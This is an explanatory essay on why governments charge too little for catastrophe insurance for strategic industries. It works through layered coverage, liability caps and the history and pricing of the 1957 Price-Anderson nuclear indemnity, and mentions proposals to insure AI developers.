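# Why governments underprice catastrophe coverage for strategic industries, from nuclear power to AI

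## How a government can charge too little for catastrophe coverage, and why it might

Catastrophe coverage is insurance, or a promise that works like insurance, for losses so rare and so large that neither a firm nor its ordinary insurers could pay them. A reactor accident that contaminated a city would cause such losses. Private companies sell some of this coverage and governments supply much of the rest, often for industries they consider strategic, meaning vital to national security, national power or the wider economy. The United States has covered nuclear reactors, airlines and commercial rocket launches. Some writers now want a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), for example, proposed a compulsory government program that would charge AI developers a fee for each large training run.

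A government can act as an ordinary insurer and collect a premium. It can also give an indemnity, a promise to pay what a firm owes to the people it has harmed, for a small fee or for nothing. A promise to pay only the losses above what firms and private insurers cover is called a backstop. In any of these forms, charging less than the coverage is worth is a subsidy, and it is industrial policy if the government does it to build up or protect a chosen industry. It is an unusual kind of industrial policy because the treasury may pay out nothing for decades.

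### Layers, retentions and caps

Insurers divide a possible loss into layers and make a different payer responsible for each. The firm or its private insurers must bear the first layer, called the retention. The government may cover a public layer above that, paying for losses beyond the retention up to a fixed amount. The law may also set a liability cap, which limits what the firm must pay for one accident, however great the harm. If the cap coincides with the top of the public layer, nobody owes the victims anything for the harm beyond it.

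Write L for the loss in a given year, A for the retention and C for the size of the public layer. The government pays nothing if L is below A, pays L − A if the loss ends inside the layer, and pays C if the loss runs past the top. Its average yearly payout is therefore

E[min(max(L − A, 0), C)]

where E stands for the average over all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Torregrosa (2002), in *Federal Reinsurance for Disasters*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that estimates for Congress what legislation will cost, applied the same rule to a layer between $25 billion and $50 billion of damage from a natural disaster. A $23 billion disaster would cost the government nothing, a $33 billion disaster would cost it $8 billion, and a $60 billion disaster would cost it $25 billion, the full width of the layer.

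Suppose a plant has only two possible accidents. The retention is $0.5 billion, the public layer is $5 billion, and a liability cap bars claims above $5.5 billion.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Retention pays | Public layer pays | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $14.5 billion |
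| Average per year | | $0.55 million | $2.0 million | $1.45 million |

The expected public payout is $2.0 million a year, which is a thousandth of $1.5 billion plus a ten-thousandth of $5 billion. The premium subsidy is the benchmark premium minus the premium charged. If the benchmark is $2.0 million and the government charges the plant $0.5 million, the plant receives a subsidy of $1.5 million a year.

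The last column shows a different subsidy, which comes from the liability cap. The cap relieves the plant of a further $1.45 million a year in expected harm, which the victims bear instead. Raising the fee to $2.0 million would eliminate the subsidy in the premium but leave the cap unchanged. Repealing the cap while providing the public layer for free would end the cap's subsidy but still subsidize the premium. People who debate only whether the fee is fair can therefore overlook close to half the expected harm that the plant escapes.

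The cap's value to the firm depends on how much the firm could have paid without it. Suppose the firm could find another $5 billion before going bankrupt. Without the cap, it would bear $0.5 million a year of the $1.45 million. Victims would still bear the other $0.95 million, because a firm is judgment-proof (unable to pay a full court award) once its assets and insurance run out. So the cap costs victims less than the last column suggests if the firm would otherwise go bankrupt, and the full amount if it would otherwise have to insure against all the damage. Either way, the firm has less reason to prevent the accident, which economists call moral hazard.

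Some defenders of the American cap on nuclear liability have argued that it is not a subsidy, because no accident has ever pushed claims past it. Heyes (2002) replied in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, an article for the magazine *Regulation*, that a person whose car insurance the government pays for is better off whether or not the car ever crashes. That seems right, because the firm benefits every year from not having to pay for coverage above the cap.

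### Three benchmarks for the right price

The example took $2.0 million as the proper premium. This is the break-even premium, the most lenient benchmark in use. It equals the average yearly payout plus running costs, which the example set at zero, so a government that charged it would break even over a very long period.

A stricter standard adds a risk charge for standing ready to pay a huge and uncertain sum. Torregrosa compares two insurers that each expect to pay out an average of $1 million a year. One covers fires, with annual losses between $0.8 million and $1.2 million. The other covers a hurricane that costs $100 million once a century. The fire insurer needs about $200,000 in reserve and the hurricane insurer needs $99 million. Corporate tax on the reserve's earnings adds $1.98 million a year to what the hurricane insurer must collect, so it charges nearly $3 million, while the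 fire insurer charges just over $1 million.

The remaining benchmark is the private market price, if there is one. It includes a risk charge, plus whatever insurers can add when coverage is scarce. Torregrosa cites an estimate that catastrophe reinsurance (the coverage that insurers buy for themselves) cost more than seven times the expected loss in 1994, after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake, and three to four times by 1998. For the highest layers of coverage, the 1994 multiple was 20 to 30.

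These benchmarks can differ widely. Federal disaster reinsurance bills in the 1990s often set the risk charge at 100 to 200 percent of the expected loss, while private contracts, according to Torregrosa, typically charged 400 to 600 percent. The invented plant's layer has an expected loss of $2.0 million, so adding the risk charge gives a premium of $4 million to $6 million under the federal formula and $10 million to $14 million under the private one. A fee of $0.5 million therefore contains a subsidy of $1.5 million measured against the expected loss, about $4.5 million against the federal premium, or about $12 million against the private premium.

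Whether a premium looks too low also depends on whether it is compared with market prices before or after a disaster. In September 1970 hijackers seized and destroyed several airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended its coverage of American carriers against war risks. It reportedly charged 20 cents per $100 of coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2014) notes that this was twice the commercial price before the hijackings but much less than private insurers would probably have charged afterward.

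Even the break-even premium is uncertain, because there have been too few catastrophes for anyone to know the odds. For the $25 billion to $50 billion layer of disaster losses, the estimates that best fitted the data put the expected loss on $25 million of coverage anywhere from $350,000 to $1.75 million a year. In the invented example, if the yearly chance of the $20 billion accident is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected public payout doubles to $4.0 million and the expected harm above the cap rises fivefold, to $7.25 million. A few decades of records could not show which probability is right. Heyes, who had co-written one of the two academic estimates of the nuclear subsidy, calls the problem "symmetric ignorance", meaning that the insurer has no private knowledge of the odds that an economist could infer from its premiums.

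Uncertainty of this kind tends to lower premiums, because the firms that pay them have every reason to argue for the low end of the range and no organized group argues for the high end. A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, Phaup and Torregrosa (2001) predicted in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* that a federal premium was more likely to be too low than too high, because the right price was unknown and the government would want to keep rates affordable. They also noted that Pool Re, the British government-backed terrorism reinsurer, collected no risk charge on behalf of taxpayers.

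### Whether a state bears risk more cheaply

There is a serious argument, from Arrow and Lind's *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970, reprinted 2000), that a government should not add a risk charge and that comparing its fees with private prices overstates the subsidy. A person's dislike of a small gamble grows roughly with the square of the stake. If n people split one gamble equally, each bears about 1/n² of the original cost of risk, and together they bear about 1/n. With enough taxpayers, that cost shrinks toward zero, and the government need only charge for the expected payout. If 150 million taxpayers share the $5 billion payout in the invented example, each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of owing a one-time $33 or so, which hardly anyone would pay much to avoid.

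The Arrow-Lind theorem holds only if the loss is unrelated to people's other income. If losses tend to come when incomes are low, each person's extra cost of bearing the risk falls only in proportion to their share, 1/n, so the total over n people does not shrink as n grows. Arrow and Lind acknowledged this but thought the connection unlikely to matter for many public investments. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees showed that once a project's gains and losses pass through an ordinary tax system, a person's share of them can vary with that person's income even if the project itself is unrelated to the economy. They concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

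Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications*, extend the objection by arguing that a government's low borrowing rate does not make risk less costly, because taxpayers bear the losses. They imagine a government that borrows $100 at 5 percent and buys shares. If the shares lose 2 percent in a recession, the government is $7 short and must raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more. Taxpayers thus bear the risk as shareholders would, though they never chose the investment. Lucas and Phaup also review later studies of share returns, which found little evidence that markets pay investors for risks they could have avoided by diversifying. These findings cast doubt on Arrow and Lind's assumption that private prices for risk are high mainly because investors fail to diversify.

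Both sides are partly right about this coverage. An accident at one plant has little to do with the business cycle, and Torregrosa makes the same point about hurricanes. Much of what private insurers charge for such coverage reflects taxes on reserves and doubt about the odds, and a government does not pay corporate tax to itself. The case for charging almost nothing for the risk taxpayers bear is fairly good for a single reactor but poor for a war or a wave of terrorism, which would depress the whole economy in the same year that the claims came in.

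Arrow and Lind's reasoning also covers only the layer of losses that the government pays. Foldes and Rees observe that it fails for costs that fall on a small part of the population. Harm above a liability cap is a clear case, since the $14.5 billion in the example falls only on the people in the path of the accident.

The dispute concerns what taxpayers lose, which may be much less than what the firm gains. A plant that would otherwise pay a private insurer $12 million a year saves $12 million minus its fee, however little it costs the state to cover the risk. The private price is therefore the better measure of how strongly a subsidy favors an industry, while the break-even premium plus a modest risk charge is closer to the burden on the public.

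### The reasons governments give

The most common official reason is that private coverage is missing. Insurers are reluctant to cover risks that are very large, that affect many customers at once or that they cannot estimate. The Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022) lists the absence of private coverage among the main grounds for federal programs. After September 11, some insurers cut the most they would pay an airline for damage on the ground from $1.5 billion per event to $50 million. Lenders may not finance businesses that cannot get insurance, so such a gap can stop even healthy businesses from operating.

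A gap in private coverage is a good reason for a government to offer coverage, but a weaker reason to offer it cheaply. The disaster bills of the 1990s would have had the federal government auction contracts at prices meant to cover its costs, and only the terrorism bills after September 11 dropped the up-front premium. Torregrosa cites critics who doubt that the gap is a market failure, since a very high price may simply reflect a very high risk. Gaps also tend to close. The insurance industry had largely recovered within five years of Hurricane Andrew, and by 2001 its capacity was about double its level before the storm.

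Trout argues, however, that a government cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, so it is already an unpaid insurer before it passes any law. If the alternative is to provide this insurance for free, even an underpriced fee brings in money the treasury would not otherwise have had.

One justification for the low price is the infant-industry argument. A new industry may be unable to pay the full cost of its risks while it is small and inexperienced, but may benefit society enough later to justify the help if it survives. Lawmakers used this argument for nuclear power in 1957, when they expected the protection to last ten years. Heyes accepts the reasoning for the 1950s and 1960s, but argues that a subsidy isn't justified just because nobody would invest without it. He says its defenders must show that the activity is worth having and explain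 why investors cannot see or capture enough of its value.

National defense is an older reason to undercharge. Private war-risk policies for aircraft once allowed the insurer to cancel on 48 hours' notice, which alarmed the airlines that were flying supplies to the Korean War. A 1951 law let the government insure aircraft operating in the interest of national defense or the national economy. In the 1990s more than 99 percent of the war-risk insurance that the FAA issued carried no premium, because it covered flights chartered by the Department of Defense, which had agreed to reimburse any losses. Not all of that free coverage was a subsidy, because when the government hires an airline to fly into danger, the coverage is part of what it pays for the flight. The defense argument becomes industrial policy when a government applies it to an industry's ordinary business rather than to particular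 military flights.

The fourth reason is that foreign governments undercharge their own firms, an argument that has figured most in commercial space launches. If a rival's government covers the top layer for free, a domestic firm that pays the break-even premium of $2.0 million starts each year $2.0 million behind. By this argument, the proper price depends only on what the most generous foreign government charges. Two governments that each resolve to match the other can therefore end up charging nothing without either having considered the odds of an accident.

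### Why coverage is easier to pass than a grant

Catastrophe coverage for a strategic industry has a political advantage over a grant because of how governments keep their books. The American federal budget records insurance programs on a cash basis, counting premiums when they come in and claims when they go out. By contrast, *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* (Congressional Budget Office, 2018) explains that since the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget has recorded the expected lifetime cost of loans and loan guarantees when the government commits to them. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of Deposit Insurance and Agencies and Other Insurance Programs* exempts a list of insurance activities from that rule by name, including deposit, pension, flood and crop insurance.

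For the invented plant, the government collects $5 million in fees over ten years and should expect to pay out $20 million, an expected loss of $15 million. But there is about a 98.9 percent chance that neither accident happens in those ten years, in which case the budget shows a $5 million gain. A grant of equal value would certainly show up as $15 million of spending.

Congress gets some warning of the potential cost from the CBO, which estimates a bill's cost by averaging over all possible losses, including the likely case of a year with none. The CBO expected the House's 2001 terrorism insurance bill to add $8.5 billion to spending and $5.3 billion to receipts over the decade to 2011. But such an estimate can still be zero or negative. The terrorism program that Congress eventually created charges insurers no premium, but it requires the government to recover most of its outlays by taxing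 commercial policyholders after an attack. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) reports that the CBO therefore expects the program to save the government money, although taxpayers bear the risk of an extreme attack and a later Congress might waive the tax.

These estimates also leave out the risk charge. Lucas and Phaup note that federal budgeting almost entirely omits the price of risk, which makes guarantees and some insurance look cheaper than other ways of giving the same help. The size of the omission depends on the benchmark, but it can be large. The House bill set no up-front premium, while the CBO estimated that fully compensating taxpayers would require a premium of about $3 billion a year.

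Attempts to change the rule for insurance have failed. In 1999 the House voted down a bill that would have required the budget to show the cost of insurance risks as the government took them on. The bill drew on work by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* describes a more recent bill that would have the CBO publish estimates that include the price of risk, but for credit programs rather than insurance.

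Even these partial checks don't apply to a liability cap. The government collects no premium, pays no claim and makes no promise to pay, so a cash budget has nothing to record and the CBO has nothing to average. The cost would reach the budget only if an accident happened and Congress then voted to help victims the cap had left uncompensated, most likely through emergency aid outside the normal budget process.

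## Nuclear power in 1957: federal indemnity to bring in private firms

Before 1954, nobody in the United States needed insurance against a reactor accident, because the federal government owned every reactor and all the fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made nuclear technology a government monopoly under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies build and run reactors under AEC licenses. The companies still had to lease their fuel from the government and hold the government harmless for any damage the fuel caused. The 1954 law therefore left them with the whole cost of an accident. In 1957, Congress relieved them of everything above roughly the first $60 million.

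### How liability became a roadblock

At the hearings on the 1954 law, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, said a bad accident could do more damage than a contractor or its insurer was worth. He wanted companies to buy as much private insurance as they could get and the government to make some provision for losses beyond that. The law included no such provision. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, Congress had no data on the question and saw no hurry, since the first private reactor was years from operating. Harold Green, who had helped draft the law as an AEC lawyer, gives another reason in *Nuclear Power* (1973). He recalled a tacit understanding that nobody would bring up liability for fear of alarming the public and losing the bill. This is one participant's memory after nearly twenty years,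 but it fits the published record, in which Green found only McCune's remark on the subject.

Industry executives met to discuss insurance within weeks of the law's signing, and in early 1955 they raised the matter with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the panel of senators and representatives that oversaw the AEC. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee who wanted the government to build power reactors itself, said that after a long campaign for private atomic power, the companies were "suddenly becoming a little coy."

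It is hard to tell how much the lack of insurance held companies back. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, said the company would build its reactor anyway and expected insurers to find a solution before it started up. In January 1956 an expert panel appointed by the Joint Committee concluded that the problem could not stop any substantial project for another two or three years, and called a federal insurance program a threat to private enterprise. But two months later, Consolidated Edison told the committee in a closed meeting that it would finish the reactor but not fuel it. Other utilities said they would not start building.

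General Electric made the bluntest threat. In March 1957 McCune told the committee that without an indemnity law the company would stop work on the Dresden reactor it was building for the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison. McCune said all of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop work if it could not get liability protection. But after an earlier version of the bill died the summer before, industry representatives privately assured AEC chairman Lewis Strauss that the delay would not hold up their reactors. Strauss told Republican leaders that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass.

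Companies that might get a subsidy had good reason to exaggerate in their testimony, and these had kept building for two years without one. But they expected Congress to rescue them, so their building doesn't show what they would have done if it had refused. The exposure was real in any case. A utility that staked its whole net worth on one experimental plant would have had trouble explaining this to its shareholders or to the state commission that set its rates. The testimony establishes that companies wanted coverage to be available, but it is much weaker evidence that the coverage had to be cheap.

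### Sixty million dollars from the insurers

Private insurers had no accident records to work from. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its files and visit its plants. They reported that the chance of a catastrophe was remote but that its potential size was more serious than anything known in industry. They worried less about damage to the plant than about third-party liability, which covers neighbors' claims for injury, contaminated land or lost property.

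No single company could carry such a risk, so the insurers formed pools, in which many companies each pledged a share. By May 1956 there were three pools, which together expected to offer $60 million to $65 million in coverage for each installation. The most that insurers had ever made available to any other American industry was $15 million. The insurers believed that their responsibility ended there and that someone else should deal with any losses above that amount.

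The insurers' reluctance also shaped the federal program. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed agencies' proposals, wanted private insurers to write the upper layer of coverage and the government to reinsure them. The insurers objected to having the government in their business, and the AEC, which preferred a plain indemnity, did little to promote the Bureau's idea. The Joint Committee chose indemnity, which was simpler to run but meant that no underwriter would ever have to assess and price the risk in the upper layer.

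### What the Act provided

The Price-Anderson Act is named after Congressman Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had once run an insurance agency. President Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1957, as Public Law 85-256 (U.S. Congress, 1957). The act works in four steps.

The owner of a reactor first had to show that it could pay claims up to a set amount. For a power plant of 100,000 electrical kilowatts or more, the Act set this at the maximum amount available from private sources. The insurance pools were then offering $60 million, a figure that does not appear in the Act. The owner could also meet the requirement in other ways, such as by insuring itself.

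The owner must then sign an indemnity agreement with the AEC, under which the government pays claims above the private layer, up to $500 million per accident. The agreement protects everyone who might be liable, including the reactor's designer and parts suppliers. In an example from the Joint Committee's report, the indemnity would cover an airline whose plane crashed into a reactor because someone had serviced its engine carelessly.

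The Act also caps the total these parties can owe for one accident at the $500 million plus the required private coverage, or $560 million in 1957. The costs of investigating claims and defending lawsuits come out of the same sum, so victims would receive less than the full amount.

If claims threaten to exceed the cap, a federal court can freeze payments and divide the money among the claimants. An accident at Dresden that did $900 million of damage would have cost the pools $60 million and the Treasury $500 million, leaving at most 62 cents for each dollar of damage. Congress might then vote more money. The Joint Committee originally planned for special legislation to deal with damage above the cap, but the Act did not commit the government to pay for it.

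The Act also created no new liability. The coverage protected companies from the first dollar of liability, but victims still had to win their cases under state law. Most states, as Green notes, required proof of fault, and a serious accident might well destroy the evidence.

The program was supposed to be a temporary, ten-year aid to an infant industry. Only licenses issued between August 30, 1954, and August 1, 1967, qualified, and the committee hoped that by 1967 insurers would know enough to take over. But each agreement ran for the life of the license, up to forty years, so a reactor licensed in the last month could have kept its federal coverage until 2007, even if Congress had never renewed the program.

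In exchange for the coverage, companies and regulators also took on new procedural requirements. Anderson attached provisions that the AEC had resisted as slow and burdensome but accepted because it wanted the indemnity. They gave the AEC's panel of outside safety experts a permanent legal basis, made its reports on reactors public and required a hearing on every power-reactor license.

### Where the $500 million came from

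The $500 million ceiling was a political choice. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, proposed it to Anderson in 1956. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Ramey had no hard evidence about what a realistic figure would be and picked the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson readily accepted it. He argued that a promise without a ceiling would look like "a blank check" to budget-minded colleagues, and that an industry that held out for more might end up with nothing.

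The AEC drafted a bill under which the government would pay every claim above the private layer, because its staff thought any limit would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. This would have exposed the Treasury to much larger losses but protected the public from uncompensated losses. Anderson's version protected the budget by capping the government's payments and protected the companies by capping their liability at the same point, so victims would bear any harm above it.

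The committee kept its figure of $500 million despite some warning that it might be too little. Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, testified in May 1956. His highest damage figure was $200 million, for a reactor of 100,000 thermal kilowatts that released everything it had accumulated in 100 days. (Thermal kilowatts measure the heat a reactor produces, and the AEC assumed that it took four of them to make one kilowatt of electricity.) Anderson asked why, in that case, the AEC needed an unlimited promise. But Libby's reactor was an eighth the size of Dresden, and in June the AEC sent corrected figures of $180 million to $900 million for a plant of Dresden's size. Anderson had also seen a private estimate of $5 billion. He described it at the hearings as a composite of a hundred guesses, and said the people who made them would not let anyone publish it.

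### The 1957 accident study

Anderson asked the AEC for a proper estimate, and the agency gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government-funded research center in New York. The report reached the Joint Committee in March 1957 and soon became known by its document number, WASH-740.

The study imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, about 30 miles from a large city, that had run for 180 days and built up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive waste of the chain reaction. In the mildest of three accidents, the containment building held all of this waste, and the public's only losses came from evacuation and temporary limits on land use. In the worst, half of the fission products escaped. Depending mostly on the weather, that accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure between zero and 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and about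 $7 billion of property damage. The new law's $560 million would have covered 8% of $7 billion in property damage, before any payment for deaths and injuries. The study described its figures as rough approximations and set no upper limit, since some combinations of weather and bad luck could cause more harm.

WASH-740 expressed even less certainty about the odds of a major accident. It said that fifteen years of reactor operation without a disaster proved little, and that the odds could not be calculated from the chances of separate failures because nobody knew those chances. The study therefore turned to expert opinion. Many experts refused to give a number, and those who agreed put the yearly chance of a major release outside the containment at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for each reactor. The study warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

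Strauss presented the study to the committee as evidence both that a major accident was very unlikely and that Congress needed to pass the indemnity. Green points out that the bill's supporters could justify federal coverage only by showing that reactors were extraordinarily dangerous, but if they showed this too well they might frighten Congress away from reactors altogether. They managed this by stressing how large the damage could be and how remote the chance was. Since expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, their argument gave no guidance on what to charge.

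### What the government charged

The federal coverage carried a fee, though some later accounts describe it as free. Section 170(f) of the amended Atomic Energy Act set the fee at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, with a minimum of $100. The AEC could lower it for reactors licensed under section 104, the section for research and development projects, so some early plants may have paid less than the full rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, still has a fee schedule that uses the same kind of formula, with lower rates where the federal layer is smaller.

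The belief that the coverage was free may come from the AEC's first draft, which would have charged each reactor owner $100 a year for paperwork and nothing for the indemnity. AEC staff argued that nobody could calculate a charge without knowing the likelihood or size of an accident. The Bureau of the Budget replied that the protection had a monetary value, that giving it away would be a subsidy, and that other industries would cite the precedent. The AEC gave in and rewrote the clause to require a "reasonable" annual charge, which it would set after looking at what private insurers charged for the first layer. That would have tied the public price to a market price, but the Act replaced it with the flat $30.

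For a large reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, a size that became common later, the fee comes to $90,000 a year for $500 million of federal coverage. At that rate, the government would break even if such reactors used up the full coverage once in about 5,600 years of combined operation. A hundred of them would together pay $9 million a year and take about 56 years to cover one full payout.

The reactors of 1957 were smaller, and their operators paid less for the same federal indemnity. At the AEC's conversion rate, Dresden's 200,000 electrical kilowatts correspond to 800,000 thermal kilowatts and a full fee of $24,000 a year. In February 1957 the private insurance pools quoted Dresden $250,000 a year for their layer, more than ten times the federal fee for about an eighth as much coverage. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because small losses are more likely than huge ones and the first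 million dollars of coverage always costs the most. The pools charged much less for higher layers, but they set a minimum for power reactors of $1,000 a year for each additional $1 million. At that rate, $500 million of coverage would have cost $500,000 a year.

| Basis for the charge | Yearly cost to Dresden of $500 million of coverage |
|---|---|
| AEC staff's first draft | $100 |
| Break-even, if the chance of a full payout is 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 |
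| The Act's full fee | $24,000 |
| Break-even, if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Private insurers' minimum rate | $500,000 |

Whether the government undercharged therefore depends on the benchmark. At the highest accident odds the Brookhaven experts gave, the $24,000 fee was nearly five times the expected payout. Nobody in 1957 could have shown that the fee was below the break-even premium. But if the experts were too optimistic by a factor of ten, which the study gave no grounds for ruling out, the fee covered less than half of the expected payout.

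The government's fee was about one-twentieth of the private rate. That rate is an imperfect benchmark because the pools had no accident statistics, promised to refund much of the premium after ten years if losses stayed small, and were unwilling to sell $500 million of coverage at any price. But most of the difference is what an insurer charges for not knowing the odds of an accident. The government knew no more about those odds than the pools did, yet it charged almost nothing for the uncertainty.

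The full federal fee also depended only on a reactor's heat output, while the pools rated each reactor on its type, use, size, location and containment. An owner who chose a remote site or built a stronger containment building therefore saved nothing on the federal fee. The Act let the AEC consider location and other hazards only when setting fee reductions for the research and development licenses.

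The Budget Bureau fought over the fee, but by the Brookhaven figures the liability cap was probably the more valuable subsidy. An accident that did $7 billion of damage would leave $6.44 billion above the cap. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, that is an expected loss of about $64,000 a year that the owner would never have to pay, compared with $5,000 in the federal layer. This calculation overstates what the cap was worth to the owner, because it assumes the worst outcome in the study and because a bankrupt utility could not have paid $7 billion anyway. Economists later tried to make better estimates.

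### Private enterprise, victims and foreign reactors

The Act gives two purposes, protecting the public and helping a nuclear industry grow, and ties both to national security and the general welfare. The record from 1956 suggests that encouraging the industry came first. According to minutes of an AEC meeting, the agency's general counsel, William Mitchell, explained that the staff had written the indemnity proposal to encourage companies to build and operate power reactors. The official in charge of licensing told the Joint Committee that the AEC was "trying to remove a roadblock" and had not approached the bill as disaster insurance for the public.

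Compensating victims became more important as the bill advanced. In March 1956, a Columbia University report for the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that the AEC's duty to protect the public should include paying people harmed by the atomic program. Mazuzan and Walker credit the report with making compensation as prominent an aim as protecting industry. Committee members also pressed for it, and by 1965 the committee was calling it the Act's primary purpose. Recent official accounts, such as *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), prepared for the NRC, give both reasons. The 1957 terms fit the earlier aim of protecting industry better, because a law written mainly for victims would probably not have capped their claims at a figure halfway between zero and a billion dollars or left them to prove fault.

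Green lists competition with other countries among the reasons for opening the field to private firms in 1954. Britain and the Soviet Union could both develop civilian nuclear power at the time, and many in Washington believed free enterprise would make it affordable sooner. By 1956 Democrats on the Joint Committee were saying the United States had fallen behind both countries. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee called the competition "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat."

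But Gore was arguing for a different bill, Gore-Holifield, which would have directed the AEC to build and run several large reactors itself because the bill's sponsors did not trust private companies to move fast enough. The Eisenhower administration opposed it and backed the indemnity. The people who talked most about the race therefore wanted public ownership, under which the government would have borne the accident risk as owner, with no company to indemnify. Supporters of the indemnity mostly talked about private investment.

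The race did affect the indemnity's timing. Democrats treated the Gore-Holifield bill and the indemnity bill as parts of one program. After the House rejected Gore-Holifield by 203 votes to 191 in July 1956, Democratic leaders declined to bring up the indemnity bill, and it died with that Congress. The delay gave Brookhaven time to finish its study and the insurers time to publish their rates. The members who voted in 1957 therefore had better information about the risk and its market price than they would have a year earlier, but they passed substantially the same indemnity.

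There is little evidence that international rivalry affected the price. In Mazuzan and Walker's account, the dispute over the fee was about subsidy, precedent and the difficulty of estimating the risk, while the ceiling came from Ramey's guess and Anderson's worry about budget-minded colleagues. Britain and the Soviet Union come up instead in the fight over who should build reactors. At most, rivalry helped to create a private industry in 1954, which then needed someone to cover its accidents.

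The Suez crisis is an even weaker explanation for the bill. Egypt seized the canal in late July 1956, a month after the Joint Committee had approved the bill, and the versions that Price and Anderson reintroduced in January 1957 differed only in minor wording. The crisis did make Western governments anxious about their oil supplies and may have made nuclear power more attractive to members voting in 1957.

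### Holifield's objections

Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent in writing, and did so twice, on different grounds. The 1956 dissent was about safety. Holifield argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully insure a reactor, Congress should treat that as a warning. In Holifield's view, voting for the bill meant gambling with the lives of people in every city near a private reactor, and the first reactors should be built on isolated government land instead. The insurers' refusal was weaker evidence of danger than Holifield suggested, because they could have declined to cover losses they could neither estimate nor afford without thinking an accident likely. The argument about location was stronger, because companies that owed nothing beyond the cap had less reason to pay for remote sites and the long power lines they required.

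In his second dissent, in 1957, Holifield also argued that the bill was a substantial subsidy to the nuclear industry and that its supporters were hiding this behind talk of protecting the public. He cited the Brookhaven study to warn that the government's liability could reach several billion dollars. The bill limited the federal payment to $500 million, so on paper he was wrong. But his warning makes sense if Congress would have paid more rather than leave victims with eight cents on the dollar, as the committee's own plan for special legislation suggests. The government would then have been carrying an unlimited risk above the $500 million, for which it charged nothing.

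Holifield also objected that the bill weakened Congress's control over spending, because it let the AEC sign indemnity agreements before Congress had appropriated any money to honor them. A grant of the same value would have needed an appropriation first.

None of this persuaded the House, which had trouble keeping a quorum while Holifield and Price debated. Holifield said the money mattered less than the danger to human lives, and proposed an amendment forbidding the AEC to license any reactor that had received an unfavorable report from its safety committee. The amendment failed overwhelmingly. The House then passed the bill by voice vote, and the Senate passed it without debate.

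## What the nuclear liability limit has been worth to reactor owners

The 1957 Act gave reactor owners a layer of federal coverage for a small fee and capped what they could owe. The federal coverage ended for large reactors in 1982, but the cap remains. Its value is hard to measure because no accident has come near the cap and no market sets a price for the losses above it. Estimates based on insurance premiums range from about $3,000 to $60 million a year for each reactor.

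### How owners replaced the government

In 1975 Congress amended the Act so that reactor owners would gradually take over the government's layer. If an accident used up the private insurance, the owners of all large reactors would share the excess, up to $5 million for each reactor. The cap stayed at $560 million, so every new reactor reduced the federal share by $5 million. Partway through the change, Reason's *Who Should Pay for Nuclear Accidents?* reported that insurers offered $140 million and the owners of 72 reactors were responsible for another $360 million, which left the government responsible for the last $60 million. Once private insurance reached $160 million, 80 reactors were enough to cover the rest, and the federal layer for large reactors ended in 1982.

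After that, each new reactor raised the cap instead. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total at about $660 million, all of it from insurers and owners. Amendments in 1988 lifted the cap to about $7 billion by raising what each owner might have to contribute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and owners would contribute up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. A 5 percent surcharge on those contributions brings the cap to about $16.3 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the system to reactors licensed through 2065.

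The phase-out ended the government's legal obligation to pay but kept the cap on owners' liability. If claims exceed the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further relief, and the Act specifies no source of money for it. A large reactor could therefore have an accident with damage far above the cap, and the Treasury would not have to pay anything. The victims would bear the losses above the cap.

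Plants under 100 electrical megawatts never joined the owners' pool, so they are still covered by something close to the 1957 arrangement. Their owners must buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the number of people nearby. The government pays for harm above that, up to a total of $560 million, which is the limit on liability. All the commercial reactors now running in the United States are too large to qualify, but some new designs are small enough. A NuScale plant could hold six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Together they would produce more than twice as much electricity as Dresden did, yet one $74 million policy would cover all six, and the government would be responsible for the next $486 million. The plant's liability cap would be about one twenty-ninth of a large reactor's, and inflation has been reducing the value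 of that $560 million since 1957.

### Inferring the risk from insurance premiums

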